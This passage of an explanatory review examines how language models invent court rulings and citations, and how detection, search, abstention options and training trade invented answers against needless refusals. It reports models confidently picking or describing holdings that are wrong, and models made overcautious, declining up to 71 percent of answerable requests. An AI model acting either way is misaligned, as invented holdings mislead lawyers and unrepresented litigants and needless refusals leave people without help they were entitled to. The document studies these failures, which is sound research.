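where a *nat* is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The spread is the same as for about 3.6 equally common stories. If all ten summaries give the same account, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero. If all ten differ, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

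The ten summaries have to be sampled at a temperature above zero, because at zero they would be nearly identical, and the entropy low, whether or not the model had invented them. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the wrong one as more uncertain 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the same calculation on exact wording. It also did better than asking the model whether its own answer was true. The researchers conclude that models contain more information about the gaps in their knowledge than a single reply shows.

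Whole summaries are harder to compare than short answers, because two long texts rarely imply each other in every detail. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims and turned each claim into questions. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. For a ruling, the same method would compare answers to "Who won?" and "On what ground?" separately. In the example above, seven of the ten summaries agree that the appeal failed, so the entropy for the outcome is lower than for the summary as a whole.

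True answers can still look uncertain if the grouping is too fine. One model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in some answers and 1 October 1998 in others. Both were right, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a probable invention. The same could happen with a correct summary if the grader did not recognise that "dismissed the appeal" and "affirmed the judgment below" can describe the same result.

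### Inventions that stay the same

A false answer can also have low entropy. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect consistent errors, such as misconceptions a model has learned from its training data. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same output in all ten runs for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on one set of general questions.

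Tan, Sun and colleagues studied this in more detail with trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if the model's top answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy ranked right and wrong answers correctly 82 to 92 percent of the time when the errors varied, but only 36 to 54 percent of the time when they were self-consistent, which is about as well as guessing or worse.

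A guess about an unread ruling can easily be this stable. If a model has read nothing about the outcome and gives "affirmed" a probability of 95 percent only because most appeals of that kind fail, ten samples at a temperature of 1 will all agree about 60 percent of the time. At 0.5, the temperature Tan and colleagues used, that rises to about 97 percent.

Asking a different model may help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen repeated the same error. The advantage is probably smaller for generic details of rulings, because models trained on similar legal text tend to guess the same common outcome.

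Kim and colleagues use variation to draw a different distinction. They ask each question in many equivalent wordings and check whether any of them produces the right answer. If one does, they assume the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and call the error a "semantic illusion". They reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that no rewording corrects, which almost reverses the emphasis of Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Both definitions apply when a model gives ten different false accounts of an obscure ruling, because the accounts are arbitrary and none is right.

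The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations is useful for choosing a remedy. In a re-evaluation of 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Rewording a request can help a model recall a famous case, but it can't supply the facts of a case the model never learned.

For court decisions, though, a lucky guess can look like knowledge in this test. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing the ground of a decision will be right at least once in ten wordings about 89 percent of the time. If the outcome can only be "affirmed" or "reversed", at least one lucky answer is almost certain. The test is therefore more convincing for names and dates than for outcomes.

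### What happened when researchers checked 300 holdings

The best evidence on matching answers about court rulings comes from the data behind *Large Legal Fictions*. The paper labelled a holding as hallucinated only if a model's two answers contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these holdings, one per case, by hand against the Westlaw database.

The original labels marked 115 of the 300 holdings as not hallucinated and 185 as hallucinated. After the check, only 42 counted as not hallucinated, so at least 73 labels changed. The total is higher if any labels changed from hallucinated to not hallucinated. This is possible because Liu and colleagues kept only the first answer of each pair, and the first answer in a contradictory pair may be correct. At most 42 of the 115 holdings that had passed the consistency check, or 37 percent, were right.

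Liu and colleagues favoured answers labelled as sound to make their dataset better balanced, so the 300 are not a fair sample of what the models produced. The models also date from 2023. Even so, matching pairs failed often enough to show that agreement between two answers does not prove a holding is real.

Semantic entropy might have caught some of these errors, because it treats answers as agreeing only if they mean the same thing. One answer might state that a court found a contract void, and another that the same court excluded a witness. These answers don't contradict each other, so they would pass the original check, but semantic entropy would put them in separate groups. If both answers gave the same false holding, only reading the judgment would expose the error.

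## What makes models decline more often, and what that costs

Newer models and a search tool would largely solve the problem if chatbots invented summaries only because they lacked knowledge. If chatbots also tend to answer regardless of what they know, developers need to make them decline more often, and the chatbots will then sometimes decline requests they could have handled. Researchers have tested both kinds of remedy on case citations, statutes, multiple-choice questions about holdings, and images. None of these tests involved summarizing a real ruling that had failed to load.

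### Newer models

The best evidence on successive models is still Liu and colleagues' test of eight versions of ChatGPT, which together produced more than 8,000 citations. The rate of invented case citations fell to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If each citation were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one invention at GPT-4o's rate, and about a 49 percent chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so lawyers have more to check.

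A stronger tendency to guess would fit the increase, but OpenAI changed many things between the two models, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain the increase, because a later model has normally seen at least as much case law. The obscurity of the cases doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases of any model tested and still had the lowest rate of invention.

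By November 2026 the strongest models had almost stopped inventing citations to statutes, at least in Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models questions drawn from 500 decided Thai cases and looked up every section the models cited in a database of Thai statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of 3,995, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2 percent of the sections they cited. The small open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni did worst, inventing 53 percent.

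Statutes are easier to cite than rulings. A code's sections are numbered in order, so a model that knows roughly how long the code is can name a real section without remembering what it contains. Case citations follow no such order. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) compared the two kinds of citation in essays by several models, including OpenAI's o3. An annotator marked 66.9 percent of the mentions of precedents as hallucinated, and 14.8 percent of the mentions of laws. So the near-zero rates for Thai statutes don't show that the same models have stopped inventing rulings.

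Another limitation of the ChatGPT and Thai experiments is that they check only whether a cited case or section exists, not whether a summary of it is accurate. A chatbot that misdescribed *Brown v. Board of Education* under its correct citation would get a perfect score in both. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". It proposes testing whether an authority supports the claim made for it, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case.

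Another experiment in *NitiBench+* shows that models can cite the right section numbers while describing a rule the court never applied. The experiment used 428 cases in which Parliament had later changed the rule that decided the case, and gave 13 open models the current text instead of the text in force at the time. The quality of the answers fell by 0.45 points out of ten, and the score for citing the right sections fell by 0.04 on a scale from zero to one.

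### Search

A search tool can give a model the knowledge it lacks. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues let the models search the statutes as they stood on the date of each decision, the 13 proprietary models and the two open DeepSeek models invented almost no sections. Models that rarely or never used the tool kept inventing them. Qwen3-8B made no searches, and 19.2 percent of the sections it cited didn't exist.

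Extra legal training didn't always help. iApp Technology, a Thai company, built OpenThai 2.0 Legal by further training an existing model on Thai legal text. The original model searched 2.9 times per case on average, while the legal version never searched and invented 19.4 percent of its sections.

Three language models also graded each answer out of ten, using the scale of the Thai bar examiners:

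| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 2.05 | 3.23 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

Search helped most when a model had little legal knowledge but used the tool well, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did. Fable 5.1 already had much of that knowledge and gained only 0.38 points.

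The study also includes a rough equivalent of an unread ruling. In some cases, Parliament had since repealed a section that the court relied on, so its text was no longer in the current statute book. The 13 open models still answered, and matched the court's verdict in 53.9 percent of their answers, compared with 58.4 percent when they had the old text. Among answers with the right verdict, the average score fell from 4.83 to 3.88 without the text, so the models gave worse reasons even when they got the outcome right. Some of these cases also involved sections still in force, so the models sometimes had other law to read.

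Commercial legal research tools also combine a language model with a search of legal sources, and vendors have marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. Demir cites *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which found that such tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. Vendors have probably changed their products since that 2024 testing, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

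More recent figures are available for research systems but not for commercial ones. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of a search method and a language model on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. The best combination used GPT-5 and hallucinated in 20.1 percent of answers about the regulation and 8.3 percent of answers about the civil code. With a different search method, GPT-5's rate on the regulation was 36.2 percent, so the rate depends on the search method as well as the model.

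The exact rates need some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count, of contradicted claims only, which should be lower than the main count. For GPT-5 on the civil code it is twice as high, at 16.6 percent, so the two counts are evidently based on different ways of judging the claims. The questions also concern legislation, which models handle better than rulings.

### Removing the right holding

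A search can miss the relevant ruling and return similar ones, and the model must then recognise that none of them fits. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and a blank replaces the court's short statement of what that case held. The model must pick the missing statement from five options, four of which come from other cases and have similar wording.

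Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with another real holding that had similar wording, which made the sixth option the correct answer. The other 3,644 items kept the correct holding, so choosing the sixth option was a needless abstention.

One passage says that the court should not create a remedy that looks better in hindsight, then cites *In re Bernal*. With the true holding removed, all six generative models chose a relevant-sounding statement from a different case, about claims and remedies that a party had raised too late.

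Demir also tested four decision models, a type of system that appeared in September 2026. They build on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives the results for seven of the ten models:

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
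| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The six generative models abstained needlessly on fewer than 8 percent of items but picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of the items that had no right one. Giving a model a way to abstain was therefore not enough to prevent wrong answers. In the failed-tool experiment, requiring a line about retrieval status nearly eliminated dishonest replies, but that model only had to notice an unusable result. In Demir's test, a model has to judge that a plausible holding belongs to another case, so one that fails the test might still notice an empty file.

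The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and those with a reasoning setting all ran at the lowest level above none. They also had to reply with only the letter of an option, so they could not express doubt. The leading models of late 2026 might do much better, though AbstentionBench casts doubt on whether more reasoning alone would help.

A model can pick fewer wrong holdings because it is more cautious or because it is better at telling right holdings from wrong ones. Gemini picked a wrong holding less than half as often as Claude Haiku 5.5 and abstained needlessly only 1.6 percentage points more often, so its advantage was mainly in telling holdings apart. Jev picked wrong holdings 7.7 points less often than Gemini but abstained needlessly 22 points more often, so most of the difference in wrong picks comes from caution.

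Training can improve a model's judgement and make it less cautious at the same time. Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 passages with the correct answers marked, some of which were "none". When one item included the right holding and another didn't, the model's probabilities ranked the two correctly 66 percent of the time before training and 89 percent after. Needless abstentions fell from 58.1 to 7.2 percent, but wrong picks rose from 21.8 to 38.1 percent because the model went from abstaining on most items to answering most of them. A developer could keep the better judgement and require a higher probability before the model answers.

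Asking a model how sure it is provides a weaker safeguard. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence, which averaged 91 percent when it picked the wrong holding. Abstaining whenever the stated confidence was below 90 percent still reduced wrong picks substantially, but a developer can find a suitable cutoff only by testing the model on questions with known answers.

### Pricing a wrong summary

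Demir also combined two models. He accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent every other item to a person. On the 3,720 items he kept for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent. But needless reviews, where a person had to check an item even though the right holding was there, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Running pplx-decider added only about 1 percent to the cost of running Gemini.

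Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a needless check. If a wrong answer costs $k$ times as much, the total cost is

$$\text{cost}=k\times\text{wrong answers}+\text{needless abstentions}.$$

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 requests for summaries and performs as these models did on holdings. A third policy is to decline every request. The chatbot would then give no wrong summaries, but it would needlessly decline about 69 requests, because the right holding was available in about 69 percent of Demir's items.

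| Policy | Wrong summaries | Needless abstentions | Cost if $k=1$ | Cost if $k=5$ | Cost if $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Answer only if both models agree | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| Always decline | 0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

If a wrong summary and a needless abstention are equally bad, using Gemini alone is slightly better than requiring the pair to agree. If a wrong summary is as bad as five needless abstentions, requiring agreement is best, and if it is as bad as ten, declining everything is best. The best policy changes when $k$, the number of needless abstentions that are as bad as one wrong summary, reaches about 1.1 and again at about 5.9.

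Few people would use a chatbot that declined everything. Demir tested less drastic policies with adjustable thresholds. With $k=10$, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2 percent or less.

For a single request, these penalties give the same rule as Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold. Answering has the lower expected penalty when the summary is more than about 83 percent likely to be right for $k=5$, and more than about 91 percent for $k=10$. Demir knows of no measured value of $k$ for legal research and thinks that the lawyer or firm using a tool should choose it, not the vendor.

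The comparison leaves out some of the human review. Demir counts an item sent to a person as a needless review only if the right holding was present, so the person has to look at more than 12.7 percent of the items. Half of the wrong citations passed the agreement rule, since two models can make the same mistake.

Checking citations against a database has a similar drawback. The best of Liu and colleagues' citation-checking agents used GPT-5 and caught 84.4 percent of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55 percent, which implies that about six in ten warnings were wrong. It also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

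### Training a model to notice a missing source

Developers can also train a model on inputs that should make it decline. The clearest experiment used images and comes from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026). Asadi and colleagues had already found that models describe images they never received, and Ahmed, Miah and colleagues argue that ordinary training causes this in two ways.

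One cause is that a model loses little by ignoring images when the questions give away the answers. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, and let $H$ measure how uncertain the answer is. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best possible model that uses them, and the difference is

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V),$$

or the amount of information that the image adds to the question. If the question alone makes one of two answers 90 percent likely and the image settles the matter, the difference is 0.33 nats. If both answers are equally likely, it is 0.69.

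The other cause is that training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the training loss never affects what the model does when it gets one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had received the most likely image for that question.

The argument about missing examples applies to court rulings more easily than the argument about information. A judgment contains far more than anyone could guess from its name, so a model that ignored the text would do badly when trained to summarize judgments. But if every training request for a summary comes with a readable judgment, training does not teach the model to decline when the file is blank.

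The researchers trained each model in two stages. They first trained the part that passes image information to the language model, so that it matched questions with the right images. They then showed the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. They trained it to give the correct answer when it had the right image and otherwise to produce a short statement that it couldn't answer.

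They applied this to 10 openly available models, some of them several times with different random seeds, producing 15 trained versions in all. On new questions, 1,000 in total, the original models answered blank or wrong images as if they had the right one in 45.0 to 88.2 percent of cases. After training, they did so in 2.9 to 18.1 percent. The automatic judge tended to count more such answers than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower.

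The training also made models abstain needlessly more often. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times, and its needless abstentions on questions with the right image rose from 2.6 percent to between 3.5 and 25.0 percent. One version of InternVL3-8B declined 44.3 percent of these questions. Blurring the right image also made a trained model decline more often, which suggests that a chatbot trained this way might decline to summarize judgments that are legible but badly scanned.

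A further test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows which examples cause which effect. The researchers repeated the second stage with different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Answered about a blank image | Answered about a wrong image from the same field | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
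| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

This is strong evidence that models answer without the source because they have seen too few examples of the right reply. Training only on questions with the right image made the problem worse. Adding unanswerable questions about a valid image didn't prepare the model for a missing one, so a model may need training examples in which the input is missing, not just examples of declining in general.

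The model learned to decline when shown blank images, with no measured drawback. Needless abstentions appeared only after the researchers added wrong images to the training data. If documents behave similarly, a developer could train a model to report that a judgment is blank without making it reluctant to summarise readable ones. It would be harder to handle a database that returns a different ruling on the same subject, because the model could recognise the error only by comparing the ruling with the request. Training on blank examples alone could also backfire, since the model trained that way answered questions about wrong images far more often than the original model did.

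Prompt instructions were a poor substitute in this experiment. When the researchers told the original Qwen model to decide first whether the image supported the question, it answered only about 0.8 percent of the questions with blank or wrong images, but it also declined 71.4 percent of the questions with the right image. The retrieval-status line may similarly make models decline even when they have the text they need, which the experiment with failed tools couldn't measure. A larger model reading text may make this mistake much less often than a small one looking at images, but a developer would have to check.

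The choice between the original model and the trained one also depends on how often the source is missing. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 documents, 50 of them blank or wrong, and behaves as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with images. On average, training reduces inventions from about 22 to 5 and increases needless abstentions from about 25 to 141. The training is worthwhile only if an invention is at least 6.5 times as bad as a needless abstention, so the original model is better at $k=5$ and the trained one at $k=10$. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were blank or wrong, $k$ would have to be at least about 34.

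A developer can also adjust a model after training. Making one trained version less likely to begin its reply by declining reduced its needless abstentions from 29.2 to 10.0 percent, but increased how often it answered when the image was blank or wrong from 6.0 to 10.3 percent.

### The case for answering anyway

A needless abstention does more harm to people without lawyers than to lawyers. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can usually open the ruling within minutes. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers have no access to the commercial databases, and that courts see them as the group with the most to gain from AI. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite estimates that about three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer.

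If these people don't get an imperfect answer, they may get none. The strongest models have learned a good deal of law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of ten from memory, which is "good" on the Thai examiners' scale. A chatbot that declined whenever it had no document to read would withhold that knowledge from the people with the fewest other sources.

The main argument against answering is that the same people are the least able to recognise a mistake. Lou and Shin add that a chatbot's apparent authority may make a false answer more convincing, especially if it confirms what the person already believed about the law. People without legal training are also more likely to leave out important facts, and Lou and Shin cite a study in which models filled in missing details without flagging it 41.1 percent of the time. Most legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already organised (Demir's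 passages, for example, come from judges' opinions), so error rates could be higher for a tenant describing a dispute to a chatbot.

Both arguments concern the size of $k$, the harm from a wrong summary divided by the harm from a needless abstention. Suppose a wrong summary does a lawyer ten units of harm and a needless abstention does one, so $k$ is 10. If a needless abstention does a tenant three units of harm and a wrong summary still does ten, $k$ is about 3.3, and in the earlier example the chatbot should answer whenever the two models agree. But if a wrong summary also does the tenant three times as much harm, because nobody catches it before the hearing, $k$ is 10 again. The case for answering anyway therefore depends on whether lacking a lawyer increases the harm from a missing answer by a larger factor than the harm from a false one. That probably varies with the question. General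 information about how an eviction works can help even if it is slightly wrong, whereas a false holding in a court filing can lead to sanctions.

A chatbot that declines to summarize a ruling can still help the user by suggesting a free source such as CourtListener and explaining the general law on the subject. For an obscure ruling, a copy of the judgment is probably much more useful than anything the model remembers about it.
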